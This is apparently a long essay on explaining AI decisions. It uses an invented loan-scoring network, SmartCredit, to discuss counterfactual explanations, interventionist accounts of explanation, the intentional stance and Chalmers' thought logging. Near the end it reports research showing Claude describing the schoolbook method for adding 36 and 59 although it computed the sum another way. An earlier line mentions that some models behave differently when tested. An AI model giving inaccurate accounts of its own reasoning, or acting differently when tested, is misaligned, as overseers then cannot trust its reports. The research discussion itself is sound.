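A reanalysis of the same 74 papers suggests that it does. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) separated the studies that gave participants the right answer after each decision from those that didn't. Without this feedback, people have little chance to learn when the AI tends to be wrong. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that provided it.

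| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | Difference from the better of human and AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The loss without feedback is clear, but the gain with feedback is uncertain because the interval includes zero. Feedback made no noticeable difference when the AI gave no explanations, so the benefit may come from having both explanations and feedback. That would make sense if people use feedback to learn which explanations to trust.

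But the comparison is only a correlation, because none of the studies tested the same task with and without feedback. There is also reason to doubt that the explanations caused the better results. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every answer, and the groups that saw explanations did better than people working alone or the AI alone, but so did the group that saw only the AI's confidence. Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback, and their explanations did not improve accuracy. To find out what each contributes, a single experiment would have to vary feedback and explanations independently.

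### When explanations helped

Some explanations seem to have helped people with certain tasks, including loan decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Each group had either no AI, an AI prediction alone, or a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation.

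Feature attributions, which the researchers had expected to work best, did not improve accuracy enough to pass their statistical threshold. Counterfactual explanations didn't pass it at first either. But in a further analysis that accounted for whether the AI was right, people who saw counterfactuals were more accurate, although the advantage was smaller when the AI was right. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation.

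The participants also rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the attributions. If the gain is real, people were helped more by the explanations they found less clear. Counterfactuals could help even someone who knows nothing about the network. For example, a loan officer who learns that SmartCredit would have accepted an applicant with a slightly higher income can ask whether such a small difference should matter.

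Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, using explanations trained to help people tell whether a person or an AI had written a short text. They collected 21,263 judgements from volunteers who saw each text with an explanation, and used them to train a simulator that predicts how people respond to a given text and explanation.

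They then trained a language model to write explanations, using the simulator to score its attempts. The reward for an explanation $e$ of a text $x$ with the correct answer $y$ was

$$r(x,e,y) = \log q(x,e,y),$$

where $q$ is the simulator's estimate of the probability that a person would answer correctly. The reward did not depend on whether the explanation matched anything that happened inside the model. The explanations were short lists of things to look for, without a verdict.

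In the final experiment, 1,277 people judged new texts. Those who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who saw the trained explanations were right 63.8% of the time. With five other kinds of explanation, including those from a model trained to write what people said they preferred, accuracy ranged from 51.2% to 55.2%. In a repeat of the procedure with speeches in the American Congress, people guessed the speaker's party, and accuracy rose from 50.7% to 61.7%.

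We would expect this from Proposition 1. The explanations were computed from the text, so they could not have helped an ideal reader, but ordinary readers had been getting almost nothing from the text and had a lot to gain.

It is less clear what the readers learned. When an AI had written the text, 81.4% of the trained explanations pointed to features that suggest AI authorship, compared with less than 40% of the other kinds. The explanations may therefore have worked partly by indirectly revealing the model's answer. Shu and colleagues did not include a group who were told only what the model thought, so their experiment can't show whether the explanations were better than a plain prediction. Either way, the explanations gave people information about the text that they could use.

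### Asking another person instead

If people use advice badly, one alternative is to withhold it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

Let $p_H$ be the probability that a person is right and $p_{AI}$ the probability that the AI is right. If all the judgements are independent, the procedure gives the right answer with probability

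$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H.$$

The terms cover three cases: the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, or only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the combined accuracy is 82.6%, which is better than either alone. If people are only guessing, the combined accuracy drops to 65%, and the bank would do better to rely on the AI.

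The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and predictions of whether people would be arrested again. They recombined more than 41,000 recorded decisions instead of running the procedure live. On average, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. In 16 comparisons with advice that included an explanation, it did better in 11, about equally well in two, and worse in three. All three worse results came from the study of deceptive hotel reviews, in which people alone were barely better than chance.

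Their data also show that when the AI disagreed with someone and was right, the person changed their mind only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice resisted it 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the second person. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so using a second person gained more correct decisions than it lost.

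The comparison somewhat favours the procedure, since the procedure uses an extra person's judgement in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A bank would have to decide whether a few more correct decisions are worth the extra salaries. For loans, the procedure would also need a second officer who judges applicants well. Still, most of the explanations in the comparison helped less than a second opinion did.

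### The premise, the explanations or the task

Most of the explanations in these studies were not accurate accounts of how the models worked, so the results count less heavily against the use premise than they otherwise would. LIME's highlights come from a simplified imitation of the model. The persuasion experiment used a language model's stated reasons, which nobody checked against its internals. The researchers took the explanations of the logic questions from a textbook, condensed them and added arguments of their own, so these explanations did not describe any computation. An interpretability researcher could accept all these findings and still expect a correct account of the mechanism to help.

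The apartment experiments are harder to dismiss because the explanation in them was correct. They refute the general claim that anyone who understands an output makes better decisions. Understanding may still improve decisions when people notice where it applies, since a single note about the unusual apartment removed most of the harm.

The effect of explanations also depends on the task. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the study of deceptive hotel reviews and Bansal's beer and book review tasks by calculating how much an ideal reasoner could add to what people achieved without explanations. On the hotel reviews, people had missed most of the useful information in the text, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. On the beer and book reviews, people's own judgements already reflected almost all the useful information in the explanations, and the effects ranged from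 a gain of 1 point to a loss of 2. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment.

However, it is unclear how much the explanations themselves helped on the hotel reviews. Highlighting words at random improved accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for LIME's highlights and 8 for similar examples. Random highlights contain no information about the model or the review, but they may have made the AI look more credible, which would help on a task where the AI was far better than the people. Without the random highlights for comparison, the whole 10-point improvement would have seemed to come from LIME's explanations.

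In all of these tasks, people also had to judge something in the world, such as a review, a price or an applicant. Knowing about the model helps with that only indirectly, by indicating when its answer is wrong. Guo and colleagues describe one task that was about the model itself. They trained two models to recognise toxic comments, one of them on data without any toxic examples, and asked which had produced a given output. The explanation listed the features that had been most important inside the model. These features could differ between the two models even when the input and prediction were the same, so the explanation could give even an ideal reasoner new information.

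By one calculation, the three most important features contained nearly all the information needed to answer. Showing three features improved accuracy by 2 percentage points, and showing five improved it by 4, so most of the available benefit went unused. But a language model made the decisions in this test in place of people. In the experiment on AI-written texts, a language model acting as the reader was right 76.4% of the time, while human readers given the same explanations were right 51.3% of the time.

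## Explaining an output without opening the model

The bank could find out what Lucie's score depends on by changing entries in her application and rerunning SmartCredit, without looking inside the model. On one influential account of explanation, the results of these tests can explain her score. This account agrees with the information-transfer view that explaining conveys information, but it doesn't require the information to be about the model's internals.

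### What would have been different

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, argues that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. One of his examples is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Physicists explain its strength with

$$E = \frac{1}{2\pi\varepsilon_0}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{r}$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge on each metre of the wire, $r$ is the distance from it and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. Anyone who has this formula can work out that the field would be half as strong at twice the distance. They can also see that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron.

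Some patterns predict an outcome without explaining it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle in place wouldn't prevent the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Woodward therefore asks what would happen under an intervention, which is a change to one thing that affects the outcome only through that thing. He calls a generalization invariant if it still holds under some range of interventions, even if it isn't a law of nature and doesn't hold everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring that pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks.

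Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies a later version of this account to AI. Let $b$ be the model and $X_1$ the actual input. A generalization $G$ explains the output $b(X_1)$ if it predicts that output to within a chosen margin of error $\varepsilon$, and does the same for at least one input $X_2$ to which the model responds differently:

$$|G(X_1)-b(X_1)|\le\varepsilon,\qquad |G(X_2)-b(X_2)|\le\varepsilon,\qquad b(X_2)\neq b(X_1).$$

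The relevant causes are those of the model's output, not of anything in the world. An algorithm might calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow. The shadow explains the algorithm's answer, but not why the pole is that tall.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

Counterfactual explanations are a much shorter form of the same idea. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and would have offered it at £45,000. A counterfactual, they write, describes "a dependency on the external facts that led to that decision" rather than the algorithm's internal state.

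To find such a statement, they search for an altered input $x'$ that is as close as possible to the real input $x$ but gets the desired output $y'$ from the model $f$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The squared term penalises missing the desired output, and $d(x,x')$ penalises moving away from the real input. In practice, they keep raising $\lambda$ until the output is near enough to $y'$. They measure distance by adding up the changes to the inputs, after dividing each by how much that input usually varies:

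$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of input $k$, the median distance between people's values and the median value. This measure tends to favour changing only a few inputs. The software may use the model's weights to search efficiently, but the person who receives the explanation doesn't need to know about them.

Suppose, for illustration, that SmartCredit scored applicants by the formula

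$$\text{score}=600+2\,(\text{income in thousands}-30)-30\times\text{late payments}$$

and that the bank approved anyone with at least 600. Lucie earns 35,000 and has two late payments, so she gets $600+10-60=550$. With no late payments she would have got 610, and with an income of 60,000 she would have got exactly 600. The bank could therefore truthfully say that it would have approved her if she had always paid on time, or if she had earned 60,000. It could also say that one late payment and an income of 45,000 would have been enough.

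Which of these is the smallest change depends on the other applicants. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 1 for late payments, and compare a lender whose applicants have similar incomes with one whose applicants' incomes vary widely:

| Change | Distance if the deviation of income is 5,000 | Distance if it is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 2 | 2 |
| Income of 60,000 | 5 | 1.25 |
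| One late payment and an income of 45,000 | 3 | 1.5 |

The first lender would tell Lucie about her late payments and the second about her income, although both use the same scoring formula.

The search also needs care because it targets the exact desired score. At her present income, Lucie would reach exactly 600 with a third of a late payment, which is meaningless. If the bank fixed her late payments at zero, the search would lower her income to 30,000 to bring her score down from 610 to 600. The bank would have to search for any score of at least 600 instead.

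Wachter and colleagues met similar problems with real data. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search returned values such as −0.3 and 0.9. After they allowed only 0 and 1, the results still depended on how they measured distance. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0, using an unscaled measure changed the grade average to 5.3, the exam score to 28.9 and the race to white. Using the scaled measure above left the grade average at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.5, but still changed the race to white.

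Both answers show that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the output depends on. If the bank mentions only Lucie's income, she can't conclude that nothing else counted against her.

### Choosing among true explanations

Neither of Lucie's explanations is closer to what happened inside SmartCredit, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that scaling changes by the training data is somewhat arbitrary too, at least from the applicant's point of view. A better measure would be how much money, effort or time a change would take. But that differs from person to person, and a lender could learn it only by prying further into people's lives.

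Lucie's late payments date from her early twenties and she can't undo them, so hearing about them is useless as advice on what to do next. She could at least aim for an income of 60,000. But hearing about the late payments may be very useful if one of them is an error in the bank's records, and Wachter and colleagues mention checking for such errors as an important use of counterfactuals.

Lucie might also want to know what counted most against her. American credit law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and official guidance suggests finding them by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average. If people who were only just approved typically earned 45,000 and had one late payment, Lucie would have scored 30 points lower than them for her late payments and 20 points lower for her income. Her late payments would then be the principal reason,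 even for the lender where the smallest change that would have got her approved was to her income. Barocas and colleagues point out that a counterfactual chosen because it is easy to act on might hide that a decision depended mostly on something the applicant can't change, such as race.

So the choice depends on Lucie's purpose and on exactly what she asks. But in practice the lender chooses, and may do so in its own interest. For example, it might tell her how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that she could also qualify for a cheaper one. One remedy is to give applicants several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, or a tool that lets them try out changes themselves. Barocas and colleagues warn that both approaches could eventually reveal the whole model, which would make lenders reluctant to offer either one.

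There may also be too many counterfactuals to list. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) sorts them into necessary and sufficient reasons. It proves that necessary reasons, which are short and informative, don't always exist, and that sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous. With Lucie's two inputs, one short rule covers every case. The bank approves anyone who earns at least 30,000 plus 15,000 for each late payment. A network with 100,000 inputs is unlikely to have such a short rule.

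Another objection is that many of the changes are impossible in practice or can't be made one at a time. An applicant who takes a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment to zero, so the bank may refuse them again. Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat inputs as independent because accurate models of how inputs affect one another are hard to build and even harder to explain to the public. This is reasonable for checking records but risky for giving advice. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) instead defines counterfactual explanations relative to a causal model, so each explanation specifies what stays fixed when something else changes.

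Impossible changes are less of a problem when the goal is only to explain a decision. Woodward says that the interventions need not be physically possible. "You would have been approved if you had always paid on time" can explain Lucie's refusal even though she can't change her past and so can't use it as advice.

Good advice can also go out of date, because lenders regularly retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues have proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that Lucie would get her loan if she came back earning 60,000, even if the model had changed by then. This would protect her, but the counterfactual would then be a commitment by the bank as well as a description of SmartCredit.

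### From a single case to a rule

Buijsman thinks that a counterfactual explains only if it suggests a generalization. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. If someone says that a slower ball would have left the window intact, we infer that glass breaks when it is hit above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, because the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but a listener who doesn't see the connection with gravity learns almost nothing from being told this. AI systems produce odd cases too. For example, one image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue.

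The explanation "You would have been approved with an income of 60,000" suggests that earning more always helps. That is true of the invented formula but might be false of a real network. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed five or more. An applicant who was told only that two years would be enough, and who reapplied after five, would have hurt their chances by waiting.

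Buijsman finds the same gap in LORE, a program that explains decisions by rules. In one example, LORE gives a rule for refusing an applicant with an income of 800 and adds that an income above 900 would have led to approval. This doesn't show what the model would decide for incomes between 800 and 900. The bank could find out by running the model on each income in that range. But it couldn't try every combination of 100,000 inputs, and some models behave differently when tested.

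Simplified models such as LIME's weighted sums let people answer many such questions for themselves, at least for cases close to the original. But one weight per input is often not enough, as *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) shows with an example. Someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee won't change their mind if told it has three wings, since it may have lost one. If told it has two, they may decide it is a fly. They would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings, so the effect of the wings depends on the legs.

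Some experimental evidence supports Buijsman's preference for rules. In a study by van der Waa and co-authors that Buijsman discusses, people saw a system's advice about insulin doses. Those who also saw two example cases for each decision identified the factor that mattered and predicted the system's advice no better than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice, perhaps because each rule covered only one decision. This doesn't contradict the tentative gain from counterfactuals that Cau and Spano found, because their participants judged loan applicants rather than predicting a model's output.

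### What makes one generalization deeper than another

A complete table of SmartCredit's inputs and outputs would be a perfectly accurate generalization, but it would help Lucie no more than the record of the computation did. Buijsman therefore proposes criteria for explanatory depth, one of which is abstraction. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "it pecked because the light was red" is a better explanation than "it pecked because the light was scarlet", because it also applies to crimson lights.

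Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"*, argues that early versions of Woodward's account give no reason to prefer higher-level explanations, because a more detailed description can always answer more questions about what would have been different. Rewarding abstraction for its own sake doesn't help, because it allows explanations that are too abstract, such as "the pigeon pecked because it encountered something red, or food, or a tickle on the chin." Buijsman replies that an explanation should also be specific, and leave out alternatives that played no part in the case.

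The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another reply, which is that fine details sometimes make no further difference once one knows the coarser facts. If SmartCredit responds only to the number of late payments, their exact dates add nothing to the explanation, and the bank can test this by changing the dates. But someone still has to suggest "late payments" as a variable, because Lucie's file reaches the network as a list of integers. Analysts therefore have to choose categories even if they stay outside the model, just as researchers who trace circuits do when they group features by hand.

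Buijsman's other criteria are accuracy and scope. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is less deep than the same claim about low-density cholesterol if only that kind does harm. Scope includes the number of models that a generalization covers. One image classifier recognised the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, by the fingers holding it. It did so because the training photographs nearly always showed fingers with the fish, and networks tend to pick up such shortcuts. Buijsman says the same generalization about shortcuts explains why a hiring system rejected women applying for engineering jobs.

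Woodward and his co-author Christopher Hitchcock deny that wider scope alone makes an explanation deeper. Joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to Boyle's law of gases covers more things than Boyle's law does, but adds nothing about what the pressure of a gas depends on. They seem to be right. The tench explanation would be just as deep if only one such classifier existed. It is deep because it introduces a new variable, the training data, and so shows engineers that photographs of tench without hands would have produced a different classifier.

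### Explaining a model by its training

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that training is what people understand best about a neural network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They specify the architecture, the objective (the error that training should reduce) and the learning rule (how the weights change in response to errors). Students can learn what each does, and engineers can predict what will happen if they alter one. The trained network, by contrast, has millions of weights. Interpretability researchers have since described some of what such weights do, but no description is as complete as the code.

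Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a short description of the trained network may not exist. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but people have tried for centuries to reduce Go to rules and have largely failed. A network that plays Go well, or recognises thousands of kinds of object, has to store many facts that don't follow from one another. Most of this information comes from the training data, which people can't take in as a whole either.

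The bank told Lucie that the same starting network could have learned to predict people's favourite films, so the code alone can't explain why SmartCredit penalises late payments. The old credit cases can explain it if the assessors marked people down for paying late, but they explain only SmartCredit's general behaviour.

To explain Lucie's own score in this way, the bank would have to trace it to particular cases. It could adapt a method described by Mattioli and colleagues, which is to remove one case and retrain the network. If $s$ is Lucie's score and $s_{-i}$ is the score she would get from a network trained without case $i$, the influence of that case is $s-s_{-i}$. If she would have scored 553 without it, the case lowered her score by 3 points. This fits Woodward's account well, because it shows how her score would have changed if the training data had been different. But the bank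 would have to retrain the network millions of times to check every case. Duplicates could also mislead it, since removing one harsh assessment changes little if a thousand similar ones remain.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test for both kinds of explanation. It compares two networks that each draw a picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, without needing a particular goal. The researchers rebuilt this network in layers, gave a copy of the layered architecture new random weights, and trained the copy conventionally to reproduce the skull.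 The two pictures are effectively identical.

The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, many neurons respond symmetrically to the left and right sides from an early layer on, and some correspond to the eyes or the mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that seems to lack this symmetry until the last layer. Varying single weights in the bred network opened the mouth or made one eye wink, while the same kind of change to the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

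Any counterfactual about a point's position that is true of one network is also true of the other, and so is any generalization from positions to colours. Philosophers who think that explanations must describe mechanisms would object that such a generalization is at best a sketch. On Woodward's account, it still explains why a given point is dark, because it correctly identifies which other positions would have been light, and the explanation at that level is the same for both networks. A clinical trial can likewise show that a drug helps people recover without showing how it works.

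But it can't explain why changing one weight makes the skull wink in one network and ruins it in the other. Woodward's account allows an explanation of this, because researchers can intervene on a weight, just as they can on the pattern for Texas in the Dallas example. Under that account, though, not every explanation has to mention weights or internal patterns. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused may not need an explanation that mentions the weights, while an engineer who plans to edit them does.

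The networks' histories do distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a single fixed target tends to produce the disorganised kind of network, while open-ended search can produce the orderly kind. Their detailed comparisons cover only three pictures. The histories also differed in several ways at once, because people chose the pictures for the bred network, it grew from smaller networks, and nobody had set it a target. Researchers would have to vary these factors one at a time to find out which made the difference. Even then, someone who knew only how a network had been trained could at most expect it to be disorganised, and would have to look inside to find out which weight moves the mouth.

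## Explaining a model by its reasons and what its outputs mean

An engineer may have to look inside a network to find the weight that moves a mouth, but people explain each other's actions all the time without looking inside anyone's head. If a loan officer had refused Lucie, the bank could have told her that the officer was worried about her late payments, and that would have explained the refusal without any study of the officer's brain. Cappelen and Dever think that explanations of AI systems can work the same way, which would make the location premise false.

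### From human reasons to machine outputs

Their argument has five steps:

1. People explain and justify their actions without knowing anything about their own neural structure.
2. Knowledge of neural structure is therefore unnecessary for explaining an action.
3. People explain actions by giving reasons, and reasons have content. "She has paid late before" is about Lucie, and it can be true or false.
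4. External factors, such as causal history, fix what a word or a state is about. Internal computation does not.
5. So nobody can find a system's reasons by studying its internals alone.

The fourth step relies on a view that philosophers call externalism. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) retells the thought experiment by Hilary Putnam that persuaded many of them. A distant planet is just like Earth, except that XYZ, a different substance that looks just like water, fills its oceans. The word "water" refers to H₂O when someone on Earth says it and to XYZ when their twin on the other planet says it, although the two speakers are alike inside.

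Something similar could happen with SmartCredit. Suppose engineers trained another network to predict how much people enjoy French films, and by an enormous coincidence it ended up with the same weights. Given Lucie's list of integers, both networks would put out 550, but SmartCredit's number would mean that she is a poor credit risk and the other network's that she moderately likes French films. The meanings would differ because the networks learned from different past cases and people use their numbers for different purposes. This is a good reason to accept that a network's internals alone don't determine what its output means. It also answers Lucie's question about what makes the number an assessment of her credit-worthiness.

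Not everyone agrees that such outputs mean anything. Cappelen and Dever start from the premise that the outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human texts. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that an output has meaning only if a speaker's intentions give it one, and that language models lack the right intentions. Chalmers mentions a possible reply, that language models inherit the meanings of the human language they use. The objection is weaker in Lucie's case, because the assessors and the bank have intentions that could give the score its meaning. But then the reasons behind the score might be theirs and not SmartCredit's.

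### From "unnecessary" to "irrelevant"

Even if people can do without knowledge of neural structure, it doesn't follow that such knowledge is irrelevant, but Cappelen and Dever move from the first claim to the second. A driver can explain a trip to the seaside without knowing how an engine works, but the engine becomes relevant when the car stops halfway. Likewise, a brain tumour may explain why a gentle person suddenly turned violent, even though most explanations of violence don't mention tumours.

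People can also do without neuroscience partly because they can question each other and have a lot of experience of creatures like themselves. Lucie has no such experience of neural networks, and SmartCredit can't answer questions.

Cappelen and Dever concede that internal states partly determine content. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a good theory of content for neural networks should also identify which internal states carry the content and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on them. Such a theory would give researchers a reason to examine a model's internal states.

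Knowing what a reason is about is also not enough to know whether it made a difference. The history of Lucie's file explains why one entry is about late payments and another is about fans of French film, but not which of them lowered her score, because that depends on SmartCredit's weights. The bank can test which entry did without reading the weights, but with different weights the same test would have given a different result.

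These objections do not refute the fifth step, because it contains the word "alone". An engineer who knew every activation in SmartCredit, but nothing about credit or the training cases, could not tell Lucie why she was refused in terms that mean anything to her.

### Reasons that justify, motivate or explain

The argument also covers less than it seems to, because "reason" has several meanings. Cappelen and Dever draw on the philosopher Maria Alvarez, who distinguishes three. A normative reason counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why they acted.

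Alvarez illustrates the difference with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason. His jealousy helps explain the killing, but he doesn't count it in favour of killing her. There is no normative reason for the killing.

Normative and motivating reasons are considerations, so they have content, but explanatory reasons needn't have any. Jealousy, lack of sleep or a tumour can explain what someone does, even though they wouldn't use it to justify their action. A network's weights can be part of an explanatory reason in the same way. The argument therefore applies to the reasons a loan officer would give, but it doesn't rule out explanations that only cite what happened in the network.

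The three kinds of reason could easily differ in Lucie's case. If fans of French film lowered her score, they are an explanatory reason for the refusal but probably not a normative one. If she is unlikely to repay, that is a normative reason to refuse her, even if SmartCredit reached the right decision because of the films. Whether SmartCredit had a motivating reason depends on whether it makes sense to say that it acted on any consideration.

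### Treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals

Daniel Dennett argues that explaining a thing by its reasons makes sense whenever doing so predicts its behavior. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its makers intended, as we do with alarm clocks. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves its goals.

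A chess computer shows why the last of these is useful. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits. But an opponent who assumes that it wants to win and that it has noticed the threat to its queen can often predict that it will move the queen. Dennett holds that a system people can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and goals, and that no further fact about its internals determines whether it does.

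John Zerilli applies this idea to machine decisions in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022). Methods of explainable AI often give up completeness, and even realism, to produce something people can follow, and he thinks this is broadly the right approach. People explain human decisions by citing beliefs and goals, without a fuller account of the brain, and he sees no reason to demand more of machines. On this view, "SmartCredit refused you because it took your late payments as a sign that you might not repay" could be a perfectly good explanation.

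However, the intentional stance assumes rationality, and the people who most need an explanation are often dealing with a system that has gone wrong. Someone who treated SmartCredit as a sensible lender would expect it to penalise late payments, but not French film fans. If it did penalise these fans, that person would explain the refusal by a plausible reason that was not the actual cause. Dennett advises falling back on the design or physical stance when a system malfunctions, but a bank can do this only after it discovers the malfunction.

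Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, argues that neither kind of explanation suits every case. Defenders of intentional explanation recommend it where an AI replaces a human decision-maker, as SmartCredit does. Scientists who use a network to explain something in nature often benefit from understanding the network's inner workings. The same network might need both kinds of explanation, since Lucie's bank wants a reason it can give a customer, while an economist using SmartCredit to study the causes of default would want to know how it turns a person's records into a score.

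### Logging what a system believes and wants

Chalmers agrees that people need to know a system's beliefs and goals, but wants to use internal evidence to find them. He calls this propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or giving it a probability, which philosophers call a credence.

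He thinks that explaining a network requires knowing which propositions it represents and what attitude it takes toward them, not just which concepts are active. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters because a lending system that represents some group as often being denied loans might merely believe this, or might have it as a goal.

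Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would take the facts about a network's computation, along with relevant facts about its environment, and list the network's most important attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. One extension, reason logging, would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and another, mechanism logging, would record the internal processes responsible. Reason logging could show, for example, that the program wanted to move its queen because it expected to win that way.

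He claims less about the nature of machines than this vocabulary suggests. A thermostat represents the current temperature and aims at a target temperature, and he is willing to count both as attitudes in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind.

Existing methods produce parts of such a log, and Chalmers reviews four of them:

- **Causal tracing** looks for the place where a model stores a fact. Researchers garble the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that a model no longer answers "Paris", then restore the original activations piece by piece to see which ones bring the answer back. By editing the layer they found, they could make the model place the tower in Rome and even advise tourists to fly there. But when they started a sentence with "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not complete it with the Eiffel Tower, so they had changed something narrower than a belief.
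- **Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activations. In a network that plays the board game Othello, a probe could tell whether there was a black disc on a given square. When the researchers changed the corresponding activations, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Each probe finds only what someone has trained it to find, and training it requires knowing the truth in advance.
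- **Sparse autoencoders** are networks that re-describe activations in terms of a small number of active features, and they can find things nobody thought to look for. One with 34 million features, applied to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. But it mostly finds concepts, and a log needs propositions.
- **Chains of thought** are already in sentences and may even mention goals and probabilities. They would be ideal if they were accurate and complete.

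Researchers have made some progress in getting from concepts to propositions. Feng and colleagues, whose work Chalmers discusses, first found the names and countries a model was representing, then used a pattern that binds them together to work out propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". It is much less clear how to read a model's goals or credences.

Chalmers also answers the externalist argument. If a state's content depends on the environment, a thought logger can take facts about the environment as input, or it can record only "narrow" content, which depends solely on what is inside the system. It might then record "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", which would do just as well for most purposes. His reply fits Jacqueline Harding's tests for representation, since researchers have to study both the network and something outside it to check what information a pattern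 of activations carries or how the network uses it.

Finally, Chalmers considers the objection that one could predict everything a system does from its algorithm, without mentioning beliefs or goals. He replies that such an explanation would be hard for people to follow and wouldn't tell them why the system acted as it did. He doesn't think attitudes give the one correct explanation, and he grants that the algorithm will often be better for prediction. He therefore keeps part of the location premise but gives up uniqueness.

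### How a model says it adds 36 and 59

A language model can produce reasons itself, which would make a separate logging system unnecessary if they were reliable. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case in which they are not. The researchers used circuit tracing to study how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit exactly. If the first path puts the sum in the low to middle nineties and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer has to be 95.

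When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests this may be because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance, so the two skills developed separately.

This explanation is bad only if the person wanted to know how Claude produced the answer. The schoolbook method proves that 95 is correct, so it gives a normative reason for the answer. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recall the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In these terms, Claude describes the problem correctly but not the procedure it used.

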